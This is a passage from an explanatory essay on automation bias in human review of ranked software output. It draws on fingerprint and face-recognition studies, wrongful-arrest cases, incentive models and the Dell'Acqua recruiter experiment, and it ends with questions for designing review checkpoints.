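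Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that researchers often find automation bias because they test the wrong people. Their survey counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The four that didn't all had experts do tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used either online workers with no stake in the result or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Three of the nine gave experts a realistic task, and their evidence of automation bias was much weaker.

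This explanation is plausible, because someone paid a fixed fee to judge whether a stranger will commit another crime has little reason to spend long on it, whereas a doctor may worry about a patient even in a simulation. But the survey compares only a few studies that differed in many ways, and its subgroups add up to ten studies rather than nine. It also counts whether each study found an effect without combining effect sizes, so a small study could count against automation bias because it had too few participants to detect it.

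The radiologists and the physicians in Pakistan were also professionals working on tasks close to their normal ones, and both groups performed much worse after receiving wrong advice. Expertise and a familiar task probably reduce automation bias, but they don't reliably prevent it.

### What staged errors leave unknown

Most of these experiments used a much higher error rate than a useful system would have. In the scored parts, 30% of the suggestions to radiologists were wrong, as were 50% of the recommendations in the faulty set for physicians and 57% of the emissions figures. Researchers do this because rare errors take many readings to study. If a system were wrong in 2% of cases, they would need 25,000 readings to observe 500 responses to wrong advice.

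Frequent errors in experiments may put participants on their guard, so a reviewer who sees one mistake a month may defer more and check less carefully than the experiments suggest. But participants also know that no patient will suffer and no applicant will lose a job, so they may make less effort than they would at work. The first problem would lead experiments to underestimate automation bias and the second would lead them to overestimate it, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

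The kind of error matters at least as much as the number. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the same people doing the same task caught 82% of simple digit mistakes but 31% of violations of the reporting rules. A catch rate from an experiment therefore applies only to errors about as hard to recognize as the ones planted.

Candidate lists are likely to contain errors that are especially hard to catch, such as docking artifacts and close non-matches, because a bad item reaches the list only if the software ranks it highly. Errors that a researcher invents or inserts at random don't go through that selection, so a reviewer could catch most of them and still miss many of the ranking stage's false accepts.

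## How rank and score sway examiners of fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint and face searches return the people who most resemble the one the police want, so their candidate lists are full of errors of this harder kind. The order of the list also gives an examiner a reason to favor one candidate before comparing any of them.

Suppose a laboratory's tests show that the true source comes first on a list of 15 candidates in 60% of searches, lower on the list in 10%, and nowhere on it in 30%. An examiner who knows this can give the first candidate a 60% chance of being the source before examining any of them. The other 14 candidates have less than a 1% chance each, on average.

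Those numbers are invented but plausible. AAAS (2017), a review of fingerprint science by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes a US government test in 2010 in which the best system ranked the true source first for 66.7% of 1,114 latent prints. Newer systems do better.

It makes sense to start with the first candidate, but some print ranks first in every search, even when the true source isn't in the database, and its rank doesn't show how far its score exceeded the second print's. AAAS points out that developers built these systems to find similar prints, not to decide whether the same finger made two prints or to measure how strongly a resemblance supports that conclusion. An examiner who requires less resemblance from the first candidate than from the ninth is treating rank as evidence of a match, which it wasn't designed to be.

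### Moving the true match down the list

Fingerprint examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates, according to Gibb and Riemen's *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023). To test whether a candidate's position matters, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each examiner received 160 lists of 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed first, close to first, close to last or last.

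The true match's position in the ranking affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. This effect was clearest when examiners compared prints quickly. The true match's score had no such effect.

False identifications were more likely at the top of the list. Some examiners identified the wrong print near the top when the right one was further down. This mistake is particularly harmful because it implicates an innocent person and gives the police a reason to stop looking for the real source.

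Accounts of the experiment differ on how the list was ordered. Dror and colleagues describe changing the position of the matching print, whereas Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the whole list as randomly ordered. If the researchers moved only the match, the other prints stayed in the computer's order, and the wrong print nearest the top was usually the one that looked most like the mark. Even an examiner who ignored position would then make more false identifications near the top. If the researchers shuffled the whole list, similarity can't explain that pattern. The result for misses doesn't depend on which account is right, because the researchers chose where to put the match in either case.

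Stewart and Kukucka also report that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first, which suggests that the misses occur because examiners give the lower candidates less attention. Consistent with this, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, recorded the eye movements of 121 examiners during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed an identification that most of their colleagues would have made, they had typically spent less time on the comparison and looked at fewer regions of the prints. Haste may not have caused the misses, however, since an examiner may also stop early because a print already looks wrong.

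### Professionals facing a list of look-alikes

Lists of similar faces are hard to judge even when their order gives no clue to the match. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian Passport Office, which searches for each applicant's face among existing passports to catch people applying under a second name. The researchers ran real application photos through commercial software and showed staff the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photo of the applicant. They also shuffled every list, so the results measure how hard the faces were to tell apart rather than the effect of rank.

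| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the public or the ordinary passport staff, but would never have caught a fraudulent application. The passport staff checked about 60 such lists on an average working day and had been in the job for about eight years, but those with longer service did no better.

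The specialists did much better, but there were only seven of them, so the true average for such examiners could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 85%. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups but missed the right one about as often, so their skill seems to lie in noticing differences. That is the more useful skill for a reviewer whose job is to reject false accepts. Everyone had only 18 seconds per list, and specialists who can take hours over a comparison would probably do better.

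White and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the search software. In an older experiment, people looked for a face among ten photos that researchers had picked by hand, and they made errors on about 30% of lists. In the passport task, people made errors on more than half. The passport photos were taken years apart, which explains part of the difference, but the applicant's aging can't explain the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant. Those errors more likely occurred because software searching a million faces finds closer look-alikes than a researcher searching a small collection.

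By the same reasoning, a better algorithm should produce harder lists, at least when the right person is missing, because it will be better at finding the innocent people who look most like the target. The experiment couldn't test this directly because it used only one program. A better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often, so reviewers could make more mistakes on each hard list while the system as a whole found more frauds.

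### What a "same person" label changes

A reviewer may also see an earlier verdict. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers 12 pairs of difficult faces, half of which showed the same person twice. One group saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer. A second group was told that the labels came from a human, and a third saw no labels. Each pair had the right label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the wrong one for the other half, so the labels contained no information. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The results cover the 343 volunteers who passed a check with celebrity faces.

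Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze such judgements, separates two reasons why a label might change an answer. The label might make people worse at telling faces apart, perhaps by distracting them, or it might change how much resemblance they require before they answer "same". If T is the share of same-person pairs they call "same", F is the share of different-person pairs they call "same", and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, then

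sensitivity = z(T) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(T) + z(F)].

Higher sensitivity means that people are better at telling the pairs apart. A higher criterion means that they demand more resemblance.

| Label | T | F | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

People who saw the label "same person" clearly shifted their criterion and accepted a weaker resemblance, so they made more correct matches and more false ones. Their sensitivity was a little lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. Howard and colleagues therefore reject an earlier explanation that labels draw attention away from the faces. Telling people to look more carefully may do little good if they already look carefully but accept a weaker resemblance.

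The label had a modest effect, moving answers by an average of 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Near the middle of the scale, though, the shift was large enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". Based on the rates in the table, volunteers were right about 77.5% of the time with a correct label and 70.5% with a wrong one.

Labels from a person and labels from a computer had almost the same effect, though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). A colleague's verdict may therefore bias a second review as much as a machine's does.

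Labels seem to matter more when faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* used much the same task and added masks to some faces. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, and people followed the algorithm's decisions more. Blurry security footage may have a similar effect.

### Random scores and random criminal records

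Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of the details that face-search software often displays beside each candidate. They recruited 156 American adults online, gave them two simulated searches, and analyzed the answers of the 149 who didn't guess the purpose of the study. In each search, participants compared a photo of a real suspect with photos of three similar-looking people, all presumably innocent. They rated how similar each person looked to the suspect, then picked one as the culprit or answered "none of them".

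In one search, each candidate had a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, each had a short personal history. The researchers assigned the scores and histories to the faces at random.

| Detail shown with the face | Average similarity (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
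| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Former member of the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but had no measurable effect on whom they identified, which is the choice that would get someone arrested. The criminal record did affect that choice, although its effect on the similarity ratings was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance overall. The article's discussion nevertheless presents both the scores and the criminal record as biases that impeded identification.

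A moderate effect of the scores on people's choices could easily have gone unnoticed, because only 110 people picked anyone in the first search. The true share for the candidate with the top score could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 44%. The effect on the similarity ratings is also hard to interpret. The candidate with the 98 always came first on the page, the 90 second and the 84 third, so some of the apparent effect of the score may be due to position.

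The two searches also used different faces, all white men in the first and all Black men in the second, and most of the participants were white. People usually find faces of another race harder to tell apart, which may have made the criminal record more likely to sway them. Or a story about someone's past may be more persuasive than a number.

Many participants weren't reading closely. Twenty-two picked a man who had been in prison at the time of the crime, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen. Professional examiners would presumably pay more attention, and they tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. But many people who use these systems aren't trained examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed the training, and that untrained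 staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### The Madrid fingerprint

The best-known error of this kind followed the terrorist bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. Police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag containing detonators, and the FBI searched for its source. The search returned several candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Portland, Oregon, whose print closely resembled the one on the bag but did not match it.

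FBI examiners found as many as ten points on which the mark from the bag and Mayfield's print were unusually similar. They then went back to the mark and noted additional features that, according to a later investigation by the Justice Department's Inspector General, "were not really there". According to the passage that AAAS quotes, features in Mayfield's own prints had suggested them. The examiners had started to use his prints to interpret the mark, so they had partly created each new point of agreement themselves.

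Three FBI examiners and an independent examiner for the defense all concluded that the print was Mayfield's. Under the FBI's procedures at the time, however, a verifier knew that a colleague had already made the identification, and the independent examiner was checking a match that the FBI had already announced. The authorities held Mayfield for two weeks before investigators discovered that the print better matched Ouhnane Daoud, whom they already suspected of involvement. Mayfield received an apology and a financial settlement.

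The FBI carried out both of the important checks but contaminated them. An examiner should record what is in the mark before seeing a suspect's print, and a verifier should reach a verdict without knowing the first one. AAAS's account does not attribute the error to Mayfield's rank or score. The error came from a search that found a misleading print among millions and from the examiners' method.

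When four examiners reach the same verdict, its value as evidence depends on how independently they reached it. Suppose each examiner, working alone, has a 20% chance of wrongly identifying a very close non-match, roughly the rate that Koehler and Liu measured. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong in about one in 625 such cases. If the last three followed the first, all four would be wrong in one in five. Hiding the earlier verdicts would bring the rate closer to one in 625, but wouldn't reach it, because a pair of prints that misleads one expert is likely to mislead others.

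Hierarchy can make a verifier even less independent. Gibb and Riemen describe examiners handing over a case with a remark such as "here is an easy identification", and they ask whether a junior examiner would dare to contradict a respected senior one.

Researchers later used Mayfield's case to test how much an expected answer matters. They told five fingerprint experts that they were looking at the famous mistaken match, but showed each one a pair of prints that the same expert had identified as a match years before. Four of the five changed their minds. With so few experts and no comparison group, the study can't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. In a related experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

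### An arrest in Georgia

Someone stole about $10,000 worth of purses in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, where a store camera recorded blurry video. Nautilus reports that police used face-recognition software and the video to obtain arrest warrants for Randal Reid, a Black man in Georgia, three states away. In November 2022, Georgia police arrested Reid on his way to a Thanksgiving celebration and booked him as a fugitive. He spent a week in jail before the police realized their mistake. The software had missed differences such as a mole on Reid's face.

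Someone comparing the photos carefully might have noticed Reid's mole, if the video was clear enough to show that the thief didn't have one. But it mattered more that the police asked for a warrant without checking whether Reid had been in Louisiana on the day of the theft. Phone records or card payments might have settled that without any comparison of faces.

The video couldn't independently confirm the match, because the search image came from it. If software picks out a man because he resembles someone in a video, an officer who then looks at the video and also sees a resemblance hasn't found a second piece of evidence.

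The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes another man who, like Reid, was arrested "despite a lack of corroborating evidence". It also notes that modern systems err only about once in 1,000 tries under good conditions, but do much worse with surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating. A detective who has heard the 1-in-1,000 figure may trust a match from a store camera far too much.

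### When rank counts as evidence, and when it counts twice

An examiner could reasonably object that ignoring rank throws away evidence, since most true matches that fingerprint searches find are at the top of the list. The experiments with random labels and scores are a little unfair in this respect, because participants lose accuracy by trusting information that is usually useful. But if the labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment had been right 95% of the time, and the volunteers had responded to them in the same way, the volunteers would have scored about 77%, far below the 95% they would have scored by copying the labels.

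The objection is right about the value of the rank, but an examiner who uses it has to avoid counting the same resemblance twice. In the example at the start of this section, the first candidate had a 60% chance of being the source, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the examiner then compares the prints and finds a level of agreement that occurs in 90% of true matches but in only one in 1,000 prints from randomly chosen people. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, would put the chance of a match above 99.9%, but this would overstate the evidence, because the search selected the candidate for its resemblance rather than at random.

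But the first candidate isn't a randomly chosen person. The software put that print first because it agreed closely with the mark, and even the wrong prints that come first tend to agree closely. If 30% of them show as much agreement as the examiner found, the right multiplier is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. The odds become 4.5 to 1, which is a chance of about 82%. In general,

odds after comparison = odds given the rank × (chance of this agreement in a true match with that rank / chance of it in a false one with that rank).

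The mistake is to use the rank in the first term and then forget about it in the second.

An examiner adds more by finding details that the software didn't use. If a scar or an unusual ridge shape appears in 90% of true matches but only 2% of the false ones at the top of the list, finding it multiplies the odds of a true match by 45. The FBI examiners in Mayfield's case looked for further details, but the ones they found had come from his print, so those details weren't evidence of a match.

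Software and people may notice many of the same things in faces. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that AI systems and 4,000 human participants generally agreed about which faces were similar. Howard and colleagues suspect that similar features mislead both, which would make some of the software's errors especially hard for a person to catch. With fingerprints, outsiders can seldom tell how much software and people overlap in what they notice, because vendors keep the details of their matching methods secret.

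Repeated searches can cause the same problem. Gibb and Riemen explain that examiners often mark up a difficult print in several ways and search again after each attempt. These searches all use the same mark and database, so repeated first-place results for one candidate are not independent confirmations, though they may look like it. When an examiner marks the features by hand, the score also partly reflects their own reading of the print, so it is circular to treat a high score as proof that those features were really there.

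Double counting can also happen after the examiner has finished. Suppose an examiner who hasn't seen the ranking identifies 90% of the true matches at the top of the list and wrongly identifies 5% of the false ones. A detective who knows that the candidate came first can multiply the odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18, to get 27 to 1, a chance of about 96%.

If the same examiner sees the ranking and applies a slightly lower standard to the first candidate, the rates might become 95% and 15%. The examiner would miss fewer true sources, but an identification would multiply the odds of a match by only about 6, which raises the chance to about 90%. A detective who doesn't know that the rank influenced the examiner would still assume 96%, but about one identification in ten would be wrong, instead of one in 28. If the examiner always approved the first candidate, the chance would stay at 60%,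 however confidently the examiner reported the match.

A criminal record is a clearer case, because it can be relevant to whether someone committed a crime but doesn't change what their face looks like. If the record sways the examiner comparing the faces, and a detective or juror then adds it to the examiner's conclusion, it counts twice. Stewart and Kukucka make this point in reply to people who argue that background information can make examiners more accurate. It may, but the court can learn about the record in other ways and needs the examiner only for the comparison.

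The rank can still contribute if someone adds it after the examiner has reached an independent verdict. UNSW Sydney (2018) describes a study comparing face-recognition algorithms, trained facial examiners, and people with an exceptional natural talent for recognizing faces. Combining human and computer judgements gave the most accurate results. Howard and colleagues note that such gains come from having the examiner decide without seeing the algorithm's answer and a third party combine the two. The detective in the fingerprint example reaches 96% this way.

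## Why review weakens as the ranking gets better

An examiner's verdict adds to the rank only if the examiner has really compared the prints, and better software gives examiners less reason to do so. The argument has three premises:

1. Checking a candidate properly takes effort.
2. The effort pays off only when it uncovers an error.
3. The better the ranking, the fewer errors there are to uncover.

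If all three hold, a reviewer who weighs effort against payoff will eventually stop checking.

The third premise, about errors on the candidate list, fits docking less well because most molecules on a typical docking list still fail in the laboratory, which leaves a chemist many errors to find. The argument applies better to record linkage or résumé scoring when most of the software's recommendations are right.

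### When checking stops paying

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the chance that a check catches an error, v the value of a catch to the reviewer, and k the cost of the effort. The reviewer checks only if

e × c × v > k.

Suppose a check takes effort the reviewer values at $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each catch is worth $50 to the reviewer in bonuses, reputation or satisfaction. Checking is then worth the effort only if more than 5% of recommendations are wrong. If 20% are wrong, a check is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $50 = $8, so the reviewer checks. If 2% are wrong, it is worth $0.80, so the reviewer approves without checking.

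| Recommendations that are wrong | Value of a check | Does the reviewer check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.00 | Yes | 40 |
| 6% | $2.40 | Yes | 12 |
| 4% | $1.60 | No | 40 |
| 2% | $0.80 | No | 20 |
| 1% | $0.40 | No | 10 |

If an improvement in the software makes the reviewer stop checking, more errors get through unless the software has removed a larger share of its errors than the reviewer was catching. In this example the reviewer was catching 80%, so software that starts with 6% errors has to get below 1.2%. Improving it only to 4% more than triples the errors that get through, from 1.2% to 4%. An improvement from 20% to 2% is large enough, and halves the errors that get through from 4% to 2%.

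Letting more errors through can still make sense because it saves effort. If an error cost the organisation only $50, it wouldn't want anyone to spend $2 on a check worth $0.80. The problem arises when an error costs the organisation much more than it costs the reviewer. If each error costs the organisation $1,000, a check at the 2% error rate is worth $16 to the organisation but still only $0.80 to the reviewer.

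Paying reviewers for good results becomes expensive as errors become rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. If the ranking is wrong in 2% of cases and an employer pays a bonus for every case that turns out right, a reviewer who approves everything earns the bonus 98% of the time. Checking raises that only to 99.6%. The bonus would have to be $125 per case to justify $2 of effort, compared with $12.50 if the error rate were 20%.

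### Checking only the doubtful cases

Real reviewers don't have to check everything or nothing. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who sees how strongly a machine favors or opposes each candidate, and checks only when the machine leaves enough doubt. A check always reveals the right answer. If half the candidates are good and a check costs a fifth of the value of a correct decision, the formulas give these results:

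| Accuracy of the machine alone | Cases the recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 4.1% |
| 94% | 12% | 2.2% |

In the model, a recruiter who checks a case always judges it correctly. The final decisions are therefore perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter then checks every case. As the machine improves, the recruiter checks less and the decisions get worse, until the machine is accurate enough to make up for the missing checks. Because the recruiter's judgement is perfect in the model, checking less can only add errors. If recruiters are often wrong even when they try, checking less may do no harm.

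### An experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average. Each read 44 job applications for a software engineering position and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each one had a right answer. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

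Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect. The instructions gave the accuracy of the recommendations, listed as "more than 99%" for the perfect system. Recruiters first judged four applications alone and eight in their assigned condition, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the next 32 applications, judged without feedback, and cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures below are statistically adjusted estimates.

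| AI accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per résumé | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| 100% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% system, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time reading or thinking.

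The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% systems could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker system had a larger advantage on the confidence-weighted score, which rewards people for being sure when they are right, but that result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage.

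### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular account of the experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% system made slightly more correct decisions than those without AI, although that difference could also be chance.

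Collins mainly objects that the popular account leaves out how the AI would have done alone. The 85% system would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. Those using the 75% system were right about 75% of the time, so their changes added almost nothing. Even recruiters with a perfect system, who had read that it was almost always right, overruled it about 15% of the time. Collins concludes that the recruiters weren't "asleep" enough, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

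The published figures also allow an estimate of the overrides' effect. If every decision either matched the recommendation or reversed it, recruiters with the 85% system reversed about 26 recommendations in 100, correcting about 8 errors and creating about 18. Those with the 75% system reversed about 47, correcting 24 errors and creating 23. They would then have caught 24 of the system's 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. The published rate for following the 75% system may therefore not measure simply how often decisions matched the recommendation.

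Collins also doubts that the difference in stated accuracy caused the difference in behavior. The instructions described the 85% system as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the 75% system as having performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have affected how carefully recruiters read. Collins expects the effect on time to replicate better than the effect on accuracy.

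The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time checking a system they believe is better, but it gives employers little reason to choose a worse one. In this task, accepting all of the 85% system's recommendations would have roughly matched the perfect system and beaten every other arrangement. The lost reading time would matter more where reviewers have knowledge the software lacks, such as a chemist who notices a missing contact with the protein.

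A reviewer can become less careful as the software improves and still overrule it too often. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. They underweighted the predictions mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

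### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they have a strong incentive to find them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag. At a checkpoint, the targets are bad candidates, which become rarer as the ranking improves.

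*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with targets in 40% to 60% of the images to searches with targets in no more than 30%. Studies in this field have found that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

On average, people's sensitivity was about the same when targets were rare, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The data did not show that this shift in criterion was any smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

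Demanding more evidence can be a sensible response. If b is the share of candidates that are bad, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the criterion that minimises mistakes is

criterion = ln[(1 − b) / b] / sensitivity.

For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, this gives the following results.

| Bad candidates on the list | Share of bad ones passed | Share of good ones rejected | Bad ones passed per 1,000 candidates |
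|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 54 |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 17 |

The reviewer's catch rate falls from 84% to 17%, even though the reviewer's ability and effort haven't changed. The reviewer still passes fewer bad candidates in total, because the list contains far fewer of them. In the effort model, by contrast, a better machine can increase that total.

The amount of evidence a reviewer should require before rejecting a candidate also depends on the harm each mistake does. If passing a bad candidate does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the reviewer of the list with 10% bad candidates should require no more evidence than if half the candidates were bad and both mistakes were equally harmful. A reviewer who gets used to approving nearly everything may still start to require more, and miss errors worth catching.

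Offering people more for finding rare targets may not be enough to offset their rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a 2023 study, found that rewards improved detection of rare targets, but that how often a target appeared had a stronger influence than its reward.

Feedback can make the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

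Boredom may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

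People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in the majority of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect. Mind wandering blurs the distinction between not trying and being unable to find the target, but it differs from deciding to save effort, because a reviewer can drift while intending to check every case. The study used simple letters and unsupervised online volunteers, so mind wandering may matter less when a professional reads complicated cases.

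### Rare mismatches between faces

People who check passports rarely see an impostor. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were (cited in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*).

Mueller and colleagues studied rare mismatches by showing Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which were mismatches. Participants judged each pair first unaided, then with the output of a real face-recognition system. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told participants that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. The system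 made no errors on these 160 pairs.

The system's output improved accuracy by a similar amount for people who saw its score and people who saw only its verdict, but no one matched the system's perfect accuracy. People who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match", even when judging pairs before seeing the output, and so made more errors on the mismatches. This tendency was already present in the first quarter of the pairs. People who saw the score changed their answers less when it was close to the threshold, while those who saw only the verdict changed theirs as much for borderline pairs as for obvious ones.

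The verdicts may not have caused the lean toward "match". In a third experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without any computer output and leaned that way about as much as the verdict group. The score may instead have reduced a tendency people already had. None of the experiments included a set with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, so they can't show how much of that tendency came from the rarity of mismatches.

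Kokje, Lermer and colleagues made that comparison in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026). They gave 78 people three blocks of 40 face pairs, with mismatches making up 50%, 10% or 5% of each block. Every pair came with a computer's prediction, which was wrong for three pairs per block. Participants weren't told how common mismatches were and received no feedback.

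The frequency of mismatches had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but people leaned toward "match" in the two blocks where mismatches were rare, and not in the balanced one. Leaning toward "match" can leave overall accuracy unchanged because it produces more correct answers on the many matching pairs and more errors on the few mismatches. In the block with 5% mismatches, someone who answered "match" every time would have been 95% accurate and caught no impostors.

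Accuracy on the mismatches alone would be a better test, but the 10% block contained only four mismatches and the 5% block only two. Relative to matches, performance on mismatches looked considerably worse in the 10% block than in the balanced one, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and the 5% block showed no such pattern. Each block also used different faces, so one unusually hard or easy pair could have changed the result. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that rarity changes people's answers, but little evidence that they catch rare mismatches as well as common ones.

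Feedback may explain why earlier face-matching studies got different results. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether each answer was right, while two studies that found no loss of accuracy gave no feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, a later face-matching study by Papesh's team found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback.

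### How long reviewers spend on each case

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study averaged 19 to 30 seconds per résumé, depending on which AI they had. At that pace, reading all 44 would take about 14 to 22 minutes of their paid hour. They judged short applications on a single criterion, so a recruiter assessing a full résumé for a real vacancy might need much longer.

Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study took about 22 minutes to judge 162 pairs of faces twice, or roughly four seconds per judgement. Two of the pairs showed celebrities and were included to test attention. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, so their speed doesn't show how long a careful identity check should take.

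The Australian passport staff's roughly 60 candidate lists a day are closer to a real workload. But their test had a time limit, so the results don't show how long they normally spent on each list or whether their accuracy fell during the day.

None of these figures supports a maximum number of cases per session. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were as accurate in the second half of the 32 scored applications as in the first, but the task was too short to show what happens after several hours of reviewing.

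## How to design a review that can find the machine's errors

The designer of a checkpoint has to decide what the reviewer looks for, what the reviewer sees and in what order, and who looks at the case again. The designer also needs a way to test the review, because a reviewer's signature doesn't show whether they catch most of the errors or almost none.

### What to check

A reviewer whose only instruction is to "approve the candidates" can follow it by glancing at the scores. More specific questions direct the reviewer to where a ranking tends to go wrong. The table applies five such questions to a list of docked molecules and to a face search that starts from a store camera picture.

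| Question | Docking list | Face search |
|---|---|---|
| Was the input valid? | Is the structure in the file the molecule that the supplier will make? Is the model of the protein realistic? | Does the picture show enough of the face, clearly enough, to compare? |
| Does the raw evidence support the candidate without the score? | Does the molecule make the contacts that the chemist wrote down beforehand? | Do ears, scars and other lasting features agree in the original photos? |
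| What couldn't the software take into account? | Might the molecule react, break down or clump together in the test? | Was the person in the area at the time? |
| Does the whole list share a fault? | Do many of the molecules have the same unusual group or contact? | Do most candidates share glasses or a camera angle with the search picture? |
| What would rule the candidate out? | A hydrogen-bond donor with no partner, or a very poor result from a different scoring method | A difference that age, lighting and the camera can't explain, or proof that the person was elsewhere |

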